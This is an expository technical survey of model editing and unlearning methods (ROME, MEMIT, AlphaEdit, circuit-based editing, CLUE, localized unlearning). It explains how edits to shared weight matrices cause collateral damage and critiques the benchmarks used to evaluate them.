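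Turner and colleagues at Anthropic tried to identify the unwanted connections in an already trained model. Their transformer has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They rewrote it as a network of direct connections, which they call virtual weights, between tokens, positions, learned features and logits. The same 2.9 million parameters produce all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights, so they can't all vary independently. Some, called interference weights, do nothing useful or make predictions worse.

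In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse, but other paths through the model normally outweigh it. An edit that weakened those paths could therefore expose this existing error.

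Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. But nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample were helpful on average, which suggests that tens of millions would have to remain even in this tiny model. Turner and colleagues think that a better set of features might reduce that number.

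An engineer also cannot delete only the harmful connections. These connections are virtual weights, which are products of the model's real weight matrices, and no edit to the real weights removes just one virtual weight. Changing the real weights to weaken the link from "IN" to "utions" would also change many other connections that pass through the same 256 dimensions.

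## Editing facts in weight matrices that many tasks use

Like Turner and colleagues, engineers who edit facts work with weight matrices that also serve other purposes. Suppose an engineer wants a model to complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". The usual methods rewrite a matrix inside an MLP block, and the model applies that matrix to every token it processes.

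### A rank-one edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), and many current methods descend from it. Methods in this family first locate the weights that seem to hold a fact and then rewrite them.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts in GPT-2 XL. They ran each prompt normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject (such as "Space Needle"). In a third run they kept the noise but restored one activation to its value from the first run. They measured that activation's effect as the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second.

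Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention heads later copy these facts to the end of the prompt.

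ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. A key k is the vector of MLP neuron activations at one token, and the value Wk is what the block adds to the residual stream there. The edit has three steps:

1. Compute the subject's key, k*, by averaging the neuron activations at its last token over about 50 texts that end with the subject's name.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model predict the new answer when the block outputs v* at that token. The search also penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.
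3. Change W so that it returns v* for k*.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The symbol ᵀ turns a column vector into a row. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of ordinary text, and it measures how strongly such text uses each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. Λ is the desired output minus the current one, divided by a number that makes W′k* equal v*. W′ changes the outputs for the keys in K less, measured by squared error, than any other matrix that returns v* for k*.

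The added matrix is rank one, meaning it is a column multiplied by a row, so for any input the edit can only add a multiple of the same vector Λ. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify which layer of a model has been edited.

In a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit, compared with 22.2% before.

### How much of the edit reaches other inputs

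For another input with key k, the output of the matrix changes by

W′k − Wk = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk = (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The final fraction is the share of the intended change that also reaches the other input. It is proportional to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which measures how much the two keys overlap after accounting for C.

Let C be the identity matrix and k* = (1, 0). An input with the key (0.6, 0.8) then receives 60% of the change, while an input with the key (0, 1) receives none, although both pass through the edited matrix. The damage therefore comes from overlap between the directions that the inputs use, not from sharing a matrix alone. Even a large unintended change may be harmless if later components do not use the added vector on that input.

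Two tasks that share an MLP block probably have keys that overlap somewhat, even though Li and Subramani's neuron circuits have little overlap, because active neurons outside the circuits also contribute to the keys. If the tasks activated entirely separate neurons, their keys would be at right angles and, with C equal to the identity, an edit for one task would not change the matrix's output for the other.

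### Whether tracing finds the best layer

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing is a sound basis for that choice for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, already knew, and edited each fact at nine different layers. If tracing were a good guide, edits would work best at layers where the tracing effect for that fact is large.

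A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, tracing also explained little when they measured success on paraphrases and the effect on neighbouring facts. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer when the subject was noisy. Across five kinds of edit and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in edit success.

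They suggest this happens because an edit in one layer can override what other layers have written to the residual stream. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some of them do. Tracing shows where the model normally carries the fact, which may not be where an edit would most effectively change the answer.

If several layers work equally well, an engineer could choose the one where the subject's key overlaps least with the keys of other tasks. Hase and colleagues did not try this, and they tested only short factual prompts in two older models.

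### Side effects that earlier tests missed

Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a collection of false statements for testing edits. It includes prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original answer, to check for side effects. For example, after an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English, the model should still assign "French" a higher probability than "English" for Montesquieu.

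In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found that these prompts were too easy. After they used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre before "Obama was born in" was enough to make the model answer "Rome". They made a harder test that puts the edited statement before each prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".

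After a ROME edit, GPT-J preferred the right answer on 79% of the original prompts but only 33% of the harder ones. The unedited model also fell, from 83% to 63%, so the edit explains only part of the drop. ROME lowered the score by about 4 points on the original prompts and 30 points on the harder ones. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers, fell from 82% to 40%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, with a limit on how far each weight could move, fell less, from 79% to 54%, but it applies edits to paraphrases less reliably.

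The original test also covered only the old and new answers, so it missed changes in the probabilities of other tokens. For example, the Louvre edit also made "Vatican" more likely. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues compared the whole distribution of next-token probabilities before and after each edit. For ROME in GPT-J, the divergence was about five times as large on the harder prompts.

Overlap between keys doesn't fully explain these failures. The harder prompts contain the edited subject, so its key appears and the edit applies in full at that token, as intended. The model then answers a question about someone else incorrectly. A plausible reason is that later attention heads, which copy information for many tasks, carry the inserted answer to the wrong question. Making the edited matrix more selective would not prevent this.

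### Protecting other uses of the matrix

MEMIT can insert thousands of facts at once. It computes a weight change that produces the new values while keeping the error on a sample of existing facts small, so there is a trade-off between the two goals. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue that editing methods favor the new facts too much and that the damage accumulates over many edits. Their method tries to remove the trade-off by allowing changes only in directions that existing facts hardly use.

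Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. The eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ are directions in the space of keys, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the existing facts use that direction. AlphaEdit discards every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and collects the rest as the columns of a matrix Û. The projection matrix is

P = ÛÛᵀ.

The editor then adds ΔP to W instead of an unrestricted change Δ. If the remaining eigenvalues were exactly zero, PK₀ would be zero, and therefore

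(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

If an edit changed only how the matrix acts on directions in the null space of the preserved keys, the matrix would return the same values as before for all 100,000 facts. With a cutoff of 0.01, the values are only approximately the same.

Within this restriction, AlphaEdit chooses Δ to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖².

K₁ and V₁ contain the keys and values of the new facts, and Kₚ contains the keys of facts from earlier edits. The first term makes the new edits work, the second keeps the change small, and the third limits the damage to earlier edits.

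A two-dimensional example shows how this differs from ROME's use of C. Suppose the edited fact has the key (0.6, 0.8) and other tasks often use the direction (1, 0). The table gives the share of the change that reaches two other inputs. It leaves out AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of the change.

| Update | Input (1, 0) | Input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, C = identity | 60% | 80% |
| ROME, C with 4 and 1 on its diagonal | 21% | 110% |
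| Projection that protects (1, 0) | 0% | 125% |

Weighting by C reduces the edit's effect on the common direction, and projection removes it. Both methods make a larger change in the rare direction, because the edit has to produce the same result for k* using less of the key. If the subject's key lay entirely in the protected directions, Pk* would be zero and the fact would be impossible to edit. Protecting more knowledge therefore leaves fewer directions for adding new facts.

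Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits from CounterFact, in batches of 100. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The last column shows how often the model still gave the right answer the higher probability for neighbouring subjects.

| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 8% | 11% | 89% |
| ROME | 64% | 61% | 49% |
| MEMIT | 66% | 65% | 52% |
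| AlphaEdit | 99% | 94% | 68% |

AlphaEdit does much better than the older methods, but scores on neighbouring subjects still drop by about 22 points. Its projection protects the sampled keys and any others that lie in the same directions. The keys of neighbouring subjects may partly overlap with the edited keys in directions that the projection does not protect.

On ZsRE, another collection of factual questions, the score for unrelated facts hardly changed, from 32% before editing to 33% after. But on questions where the model didn't give the reference answer before editing, this score can't show whether the edit changed what the model knew. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) sampled 2,000 of these questions and found that the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers agreed with the reference answers on only about 33%.

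Fang and colleagues also tested general ability on six tasks, including sentiment, grammar, paraphrase and MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. Llama-3-8B kept its original performance after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while its scores approached zero after 2,000 edits with the older methods.

### What happens after thousands of edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated these experiments with the original code, got nearly the same success rates at 2,000 edits, and then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often four models gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the edited prompts.

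| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

The test compares only two answers, so a model choosing at random would score about 50%. At 5,000 edits, the scores for neighbouring subjects were also close to 50% in all four models. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the unprotected directions may have filled up, which fits the limited room in the two-dimensional example. But that does not explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely after another 5,000 edits. They leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation, which also makes the collapse at 5,000 edits harder to interpret.

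General ability declined more gradually, and by different amounts in different models. In Llama-3-8B, the MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The same model also became worse at deciding which requests to refuse, and declined sharply after about 5,000 edits. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL were more stable, but they started with lower scores on many of these tests.

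The method's success also depends on the architecture. At 2,000 edits, the new answer won 99.8% of the time in Qwen2.5-3B, and the score on neighbouring subjects fell by only 4 points. In Gemma-2-2B, the new answer won only 45% of the time. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is the normalisation step that Gemma applies after each MLP block. This step rescales the block's output, whereas AlphaEdit assumes that a change in the matrix passes into the residual stream unaltered. The method also failed in Phi-3, where the evaluation results were already close to random before any edit.

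Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models often wrote incoherent text, even at 2,000 edits. A fault in the original code for generating text may be partly responsible. Replacing that code brought the unedited model's scores closer to the published ones, but the edited models remained incoherent. They could not determine whether the editing or some other fault in the code was the cause. If the editing was the cause, comparing the probabilities of two answers doesn't reveal this kind of damage.

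### Editing along a circuit

ROME and AlphaEdit change how a model completes a particular statement, but the model often fails to use the new fact in further reasoning. If an edit changes a person's citizenship, the model should also change its answer about the head of state of that person's country. *MQuAKE* is a benchmark of such questions, which require two to four steps. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 61.5% of direct questions about the edited fact but only 12.5% of the multi-step questions.

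*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* attributes this to attention heads and later MLP blocks that take part in multi-step reasoning but not in direct recall. In GPT-2 Large, some heads mainly affected the intermediate answer (the country), and others, usually in later layers, mainly affected the final answer. Many affected both.

The paper's editing method, MCircKE, therefore changes a whole circuit. It writes a multi-step prompt for the fact and a corrupted version about someone else, scores every edge with EAP-IG, and keeps the highest-scoring ones (4,000 in GPT-2 Large). It then fine-tunes the weight matrices in the resulting circuit and freezes all others. Each selected matrix becomes

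W + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are small trainable matrices, r is 32 and α is 8. The change to each matrix can thus have a rank of up to 32, compared with 1 for ROME. The restriction is on which matrices change. Unlike ROME's C or AlphaEdit's P, it doesn't limit the change for other inputs that pass through the same matrices.

After editing with MCircKE, GPT-2 Large answered 50.4% of the multi-step questions correctly. It answered 35.0% after the best alternative, which fine-tunes the model on extra multi-step examples, 15.0% after ROME and 8.5% after AlphaEdit. On direct questions, MCircKE scored 64.9%, compared with 71.7% for the best alternative. Its lead on multi-step questions was much smaller in GPT-J, at 59.3% compared with 56.3%.

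A further test on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large varied which weights the method was allowed to change.

| Weights changed | Direct questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 73% | 68% |
| Whole model | 61% | 39% |
| MLP blocks only | 59% | 26% |
| Random edges, same number | 26% | 15% |

This result favours localisation more than that of Hase and colleagues, who compared layers of MLP blocks and measured only simple recall. For multi-step questions, the choice of components to edit clearly matters. The test shows that editing the edges with the highest attribution scores works much better than editing random edges, but random edges are a weak baseline, so it does not show that the highest-scoring edges are the best ones to edit.

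Larger circuits helped with reasoning but involved more of the model. With 100 to 300 edges, accuracy was about 62% on direct questions but only about 25% on four-step questions. Performance levelled off at around 2,000 edges. Getting the model to reason with a new fact therefore means changing more components, which increases the chance of changing some that other tasks need.

The study found little sign of general damage. After an MCircKE edit, scores changed by only 0.10% on MMLU and 0.24% on a test of common sense. The figures for AlphaEdit were 0.21% and 0.25%. But these are broad tests run after single edits, and they could easily miss damage to facts that resemble the edited one.

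The circuits for different facts also overlap. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* compared 200 circuits in GPT-2 Large, each built from 3,000 edges, and computed the Jaccard overlap between the components of all 19,900 pairs. The overlap was substantially greater than between random sets of components of the same sizes. The paper presents this as an advantage because engineers could save computation by reusing parts of old circuits when they edit new facts.

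The same result suggests a risk of collateral damage, because an edit to one fact will often change matrices that belong to the circuits of many others. As with ROME, whether those other facts are damaged depends on how the change acts on their inputs, which the overlap analysis did not measure. The paper acknowledges that repeated edits might interfere with each other through shared heads. The comparison with random circuits may also exaggerate how much the facts' circuits have in common, because it matches the size of each circuit but not its mix of heads and MLP blocks.

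### When the old fact comes back

An edit can also change too little. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one in certain contexts. In their example, the edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but goes back to "Joe Biden" when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

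Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of prefix: a question of this sort, a repetition of the old answer, and a summary of the Wikipedia article about the old answer. AlphaEdit made Llama-3-8B-Instruct give the new answer to every plain prompt in their CounterFact tests. But the model returned to the old answer in 73% of cases with the Wikipedia prefix, 68% with the repeated answer, and 35% with the question. After ROME edits, the Wikipedia prefix brought back the old answer in 55% of cases. These rates are probably higher than an engineer would see in practice, because they built their test set from cases where superficial editing had occurred.

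To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the prefix, then patched activations from the run with the prefix into the run without it. Patching early layers at the last token of the subject made the new answer less likely, and patching later layers at the last token of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one. They then estimated what each block contributed at the last token of the prompt. MLP blocks made the old answer less likely, while some late attention layers made it more likely.

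They traced the effect further, to individual heads and to parts of those heads' output matrices. Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix M as a sum of rank-one pieces,

M = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Each piece reads the input along a direction vᵢ (a right singular vector), multiplies the result by σᵢ, and writes it along a direction uᵢ (a left singular vector). Xie and colleagues report that particular left singular vectors in some late heads encode the old fact and help cause the reversal. ROME and AlphaEdit do not change these heads because they edit only MLP blocks.

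However, the heads may not store the old fact. All three prefixes concern the old answer, and two state it outright, so a head that copies words from earlier in the prompt could bring the answer back without storing any knowledge about presidents. Ablating such a head would also harm other tasks that need copying, as with the mover heads in GPT-2 Medium.

A narrower edit would remove a single piece of the matrix. For an input x, deleting piece i changes the output by −σᵢuᵢ(vᵢᵀx), so the edit affects other tasks only to the extent that their inputs have a component along vᵢ. The same is true of a ROME edit, with C⁻¹k* in place of vᵢ. If the piece performs general copying, many inputs will have a component along vᵢ. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern of late heads and singular vectors in models that were supposed to have forgotten information completely.

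## Unlearning when forgotten and retained behaviour share components

A knowledge edit replaces one answer with another, usually for a single fact. Unlearning aims to remove the influence of a whole set of examples, such as private data or instructions for cyberattacks, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. Retraining the model without those examples would do this but is far too expensive for a large model. Researchers instead continue training the existing model on a forget set, which contains examples of what it should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep.

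### Two losses on the same weights

The usual objective, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, write it, is to find weights θ that minimise

L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ).

L_retain is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, and λ sets its weight. The forget loss has several versions. Gradient ascent makes the original answers less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does the same but limits the damage from ever larger changes. Preference optimisation (PO) trains the model to give a different response, such as a refusal.

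Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the two losses. One training step with step size η changes the weights by −η(g_f + λg_r), so the retain loss changes by approximately

−η(g_r · g_f + λ‖g_r‖²).

If the gradients point in sufficiently opposite directions, this is positive and the retain loss rises.

In an invented model with two weights, both tasks use the first weight, but only the forget task uses the second. The forget loss has gradient g_f = (3, 2) and the retain loss has gradient g_r = (−1, 0). Each update takes a gradient step of size η on the forget loss plus λ times the retain loss. With λ = 1, the forget loss falls by 10η and the retain loss rises by 2η. With λ = 3, the gradients cancel at the shared weight, so the retain loss stays the same, but the forget loss falls by only 4η. In a well-trained model, the retain gradient starts close to zero, so the conflict appears only after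 the forget loss has begun to change the shared weights.

Localized unlearning updates only selected weights and freezes the others. In the example, freezing the shared weight has the same effect as setting λ to 3. Both protect the retained task but leave in place whatever the shared weight contributes to the forget task. *SIMU* (2025) describes several ways to choose which weights to update, including causal tracing of layers, comparing gradients on contrasting examples, and adding up gradients to score each neuron.

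Chen and colleagues object that existing methods score weights on both losses together, so they can't distinguish weights that matter for forgetting, for retention or for both. In the example, the shared weight has a combined gradient of zero when λ = 3, so a method that uses only the combined gradient would rate it unimportant, although both tasks depend on it.

### A forget circuit and a retain circuit

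CLUE, the method of Chen and colleagues, finds separate circuits for the two sets and compares them. The nodes are MLP blocks and the query, key and value matrices of attention heads. (The paper calls them "neurons", but they are much larger than MLP neurons.) The method has five steps:

1. Find a forget circuit and a retain circuit by searching for a sparse set of edges whose output stays close to the full model's.
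2. Patch activations in both directions to find out how each node depends on its inputs. An AND node needs all of its inputs, while an OR node needs only one.
3. Give each node a value of 1 if it should stay as it is and 0 if training should change it. Write the relations between nodes as logical clauses.
4. Use a solver to look for values that switch off the forget circuit's output and keep the retain circuit's output on. Nodes for which no consistent value exists are conflict nodes.
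5. Train the nodes with a value of 0 for one epoch on the forget loss alone. Then train the conflict nodes for five epochs on both losses. Leave everything else frozen.

For a node C with inputs A and B, the clauses in step 3 are

C = A AND B: (¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C) ∧ (A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (B ∨ ¬C)

C = A OR B: (A ∨ B ∨ ¬C) ∧ (¬A ∨ C) ∧ (¬B ∨ C),

where ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

A component that appears in both circuits doesn't always cause a conflict. Suppose the retained task needs both B and C, so both must have the value 1. If the forget task needs both A and B, changing A stops it, and B can stay as it is. But if the forget task can use either A or B, both must change, and B becomes a conflict node.

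The effects of a node's inputs often add up. CLUE then treats the node as an OR gate in the forget circuit and an AND gate in the retain circuit. This is cautious, but it makes conflicts more common, because every input to the node in the forget circuit has to change and every input to the node in the retain circuit has to stay. The logic also treats each component as a single switch, although a weight edit can be more selective.

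Chen and colleagues tested CLUE on two models with about seven billion parameters. The table shows one of their 12 combinations of forget and retain sets. The forget set is the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and the retain set is sentences to classify as positive or negative. The last column is average accuracy on seven unrelated tests. WAGLE is an earlier localized method that scores individual weights.

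| Method | Weights changed | Hazardous questions | Sentiment | Unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 55.5% | 72.7% | 62.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 33.5% | 15.1% | 31.2% |
| PO | 100% | 32.8% | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| WAGLE | 90% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 38.4% |
| CLUE | 58% | 26.7% | 91.0% | 38.8% |

CLUE does best in every column, but it still causes a lot of collateral damage. Guessing would score roughly a third on the unrelated tests, judging by the number of answer options, so the model has lost most of its ability on them. Across all 12 combinations, CLUE's score on these tests fell from 62% or 66% to between 39% and 50%. The low score on hazardous questions is also hard to interpret, because guessing among four options gives 25%, and a model that had become bad at multiple-choice questions in general would score about the same.

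Another problem with the evaluation is that CLUE trains the conflict nodes on sentiment examples, which raised the model's sentiment accuracy above its original level. High accuracy on the retain set is therefore weak evidence that the model kept abilities the retain set leaves out.

Separating the conflict nodes helped. When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights in the second stage instead of only the conflict nodes, sentiment accuracy fell by 26 points. Skipping the first stage made the model 4.5 points better at answering the hazardous questions.

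Before unlearning, 44% of the nodes were conflict nodes for this pair of sets, and only 4% belonged to the forget task alone. Nearly all MLP blocks contained conflicts. After unlearning, the share of conflict nodes fell to 28% and the share of forget-only nodes rose to 9%, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the two circuits becoming more separate. Part of the change may instead come from the general damage to the model, since a circuit found in a badly damaged model need not resemble the original one.

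The CLUE experiments also varied the number of retained tasks from one to ten, drawn from a pool of 12 that included indirect object identification. With more tasks to retain, the model forgot less of the hazardous material but did better on the unrelated tests. This trade-off is expected if each new task adds conflict nodes. CLUE can identify which tasks conflict at a node, but its training stage treats all conflicts alike.

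### Reuse among the examples to forget

Sharing components can also make unlearning easier. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied why the same method erases some examples and leaves others almost intact. They worked mainly with TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. Its standard forget set has 400 examples.

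They first searched for two small groups of examples, one whose loss rose after unlearning (easy) and one whose loss stayed low (hard). To reduce the role of chance, they repeated this five times and kept the examples that recurred. They then found a circuit for each group and for each individual example in the original model. If s_E and s_H are an example's similarities to the easy and hard circuits, its difficulty is

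(1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)).

An example with similarities of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.4 to the hard one gets 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25, and should be fairly easy to forget.

Cheng and colleagues used the score to build new forget sets and applied four unlearning methods to them. The table shows the averages, where higher is better.

| Forget set | Forgetting | Retained examples | General knowledge |
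|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Easy | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| Hard | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |

The easy examples relied more on a few heavily reused edges, mostly between the input and MLP blocks in the early and middle layers. The hard examples used a wider variety of edges, each less often, with more in late layers and some leading directly to the logits. Cheng and colleagues suggest that changing a few edges is enough to disrupt the easy examples, while disrupting the hard ones takes coordinated changes in many places.

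This is consistent with the evidence that shared components cause collateral damage, because that damage comes from components shared with retained examples. If 100 examples in the forget set depend on the same edge and no retained example does, one change can make the model forget all 100 without harming the rest. The same change would damage any retained examples that also depended on the edge. An engineer would therefore want to edit edges that recur within the forget set's circuits but seldom appear in the retain set's. Cheng and colleagues counted reuse within the easy and hard groups but did not measure their overlap with retained examples.

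Some of the edges typical of easy examples probably serve retained behaviour too, such as the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which Hanna and colleagues found to be crucial for many tasks. Yet unlearning the easy set did no extra damage, possibly because training can change what an MLP block does for particular inputs without disabling the edge for all of them.

The evidence that concentrated circuits cause easy forgetting is only correlational, because Cheng and colleagues did not directly change the heavily reused edges to see whether the examples were forgotten. Their score also depends partly on unlearning, since they chose its reference examples by running an unlearning method. It is therefore perhaps unsurprising that examples with similar circuits respond similarly, although the result held for methods with different losses.

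### Chosen weights against random weights

Localized unlearning assumes that some weights are better to change than others. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued that whether this holds depends on what the localization method looks for. Causal tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the output. In factual recall, they tend to pick components that many facts share, which extract an attribute and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLP blocks that first add the attribute to the subject's representation.

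The experiments used facts about which sport an athlete plays, in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. To find the lookup blocks, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to predict the athlete's sport, and chose the layers where its accuracy rose fastest. For other kinds of facts, they used path patching to find the MLP blocks that affect the answer through the extraction components. They then fine-tuned the chosen blocks to give a false answer, adding loss terms to preserve the model's behaviour on ordinary text and on facts it was meant to keep. They compared this method with alternatives that included choosing components by causal tracing, choosing random components with the same number of weights, and training the whole model.

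Guo and colleagues edited which sport a model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. All the methods could change the answer to the original prompt, but only edits to the lookup blocks carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they produced the new answer over 40% more often than the alternatives. For facts from CounterFact, editing the lookup blocks also damaged neighbouring facts slightly less.

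Guo and colleagues then tried to recover the old answers by retraining the model on the true sports of half the athletes and testing it on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup blocks. After the edits guided by causal tracing, classifiers could also still predict the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy, so those edits seem to have changed how the model outputs the sport without removing the knowledge.

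The retraining result comes from one task. When Guo and colleagues edited all the athletes in a sport, the old answers were easy to relearn whichever method they used. The facts from CounterFact were too hard to relearn after any of the methods.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They used TOFU and two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. With each of three existing methods, they selected 10% of the value vectors, where each vector is the set of weights through which a single MLP neuron writes to the residual stream. They then updated only the selected vectors, using the same forget loss for every method. As a control, they selected 10% at random.

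They measured the area under a curve of forgetting against retention, which summarises the whole trade-off instead of one stopping point.

| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Neuron activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Random selection did best in both models, though its lead in Llama was small. Lee and colleagues had to adapt WAGLE and MemFlex to value vectors, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

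These methods may simply have failed to find the right weights. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where a model would store the forget set. They trained all the model's weights on the retain set, then trained only a random 10% of its value vectors on the forget set. They then applied unlearning either to those vectors or to a different random 10%.

Even knowing the correct vectors made almost no difference. With NPO in Llama, for example, the area was 0.619 for the correct vectors and 0.625 for the others. Across four unlearning losses and two models, the largest average gap was 0.018, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The other vectors also worked about as well when Lee and colleagues trained the model to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the forget set. Hase and colleagues similarly found that an edit can succeed without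 targeting the layer where tracing locates the fact.

However, the experiment did not separate forgotten knowledge from retained knowledge. The model had already learned the retain set with all its weights, including the vectors that later stored the forget set, so restricting updates to those vectors could not protect the retained knowledge in them.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made the data to be forgotten and the data to be retained update different weights during training. They continued training models with one and seven billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal profiles, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the profiles into six groups, three for the forget set and three for the retain set, and let each group update only its own random 5% of most of the model's weights. Ordinary text could update any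 weight.

To measure localization, Boglioni and colleagues compared each weight that stored the forget set with each weight that did not, and calculated how often an unlearning method changed the weight that stored it more. Random changes would score 0.5. When they removed email addresses from the smaller model, the highest-scoring existing method was SimNPO, a version of NPO, at only 0.515. SimNPO still suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given the correct weights and scored 0.915.

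The difference was larger when Boglioni and colleagues tried to bring the forgotten information back. They fine-tuned each model on other profiles, then tried 200 times to extract each of 100 forgotten profiles. The method with access to the correct weights leaked the fewest email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many, and SimNPO was in between. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the method with access to the correct weights.

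The method given the correct weights to edit also used a different loss from SimNPO, so some of its advantage may not come from location. The two studies are compatible, since Lee and colleagues found that location mattered little for suppressing answers and keeping other behaviour, while Boglioni and colleagues found that it may matter for whether the answers come back. LACUNA is also an unusually favourable case, because ordinary training doesn't store the two sets in separate weights.

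Further evidence suggests that suppressing knowledge differs from removing it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located vectors that encode particular concepts in the weights of two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect when the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover.

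### Closely related knowledge

The retain set is usually easier to protect when it has little in common with the forget set. In preliminary tests for LACUNA, some methods did poorly when both sets contained the same kind of personal detail, so Boglioni and colleagues always gave the two sets different kinds. Even then, AlphaEdit could not forget selectively, and stronger settings lowered performance on both sets almost equally.

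The knowledge most closely related to hazardous material is often what an engineer most wants to keep. For example, checking software for weaknesses requires much of the same vocabulary and technical understanding as attacking it. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) cites three benchmarks built to test such cases (ConceptGuard, BLUR and PreUnlearn) as evidence that standard unlearning methods struggle to suppress dangerous responses without harming related expertise.

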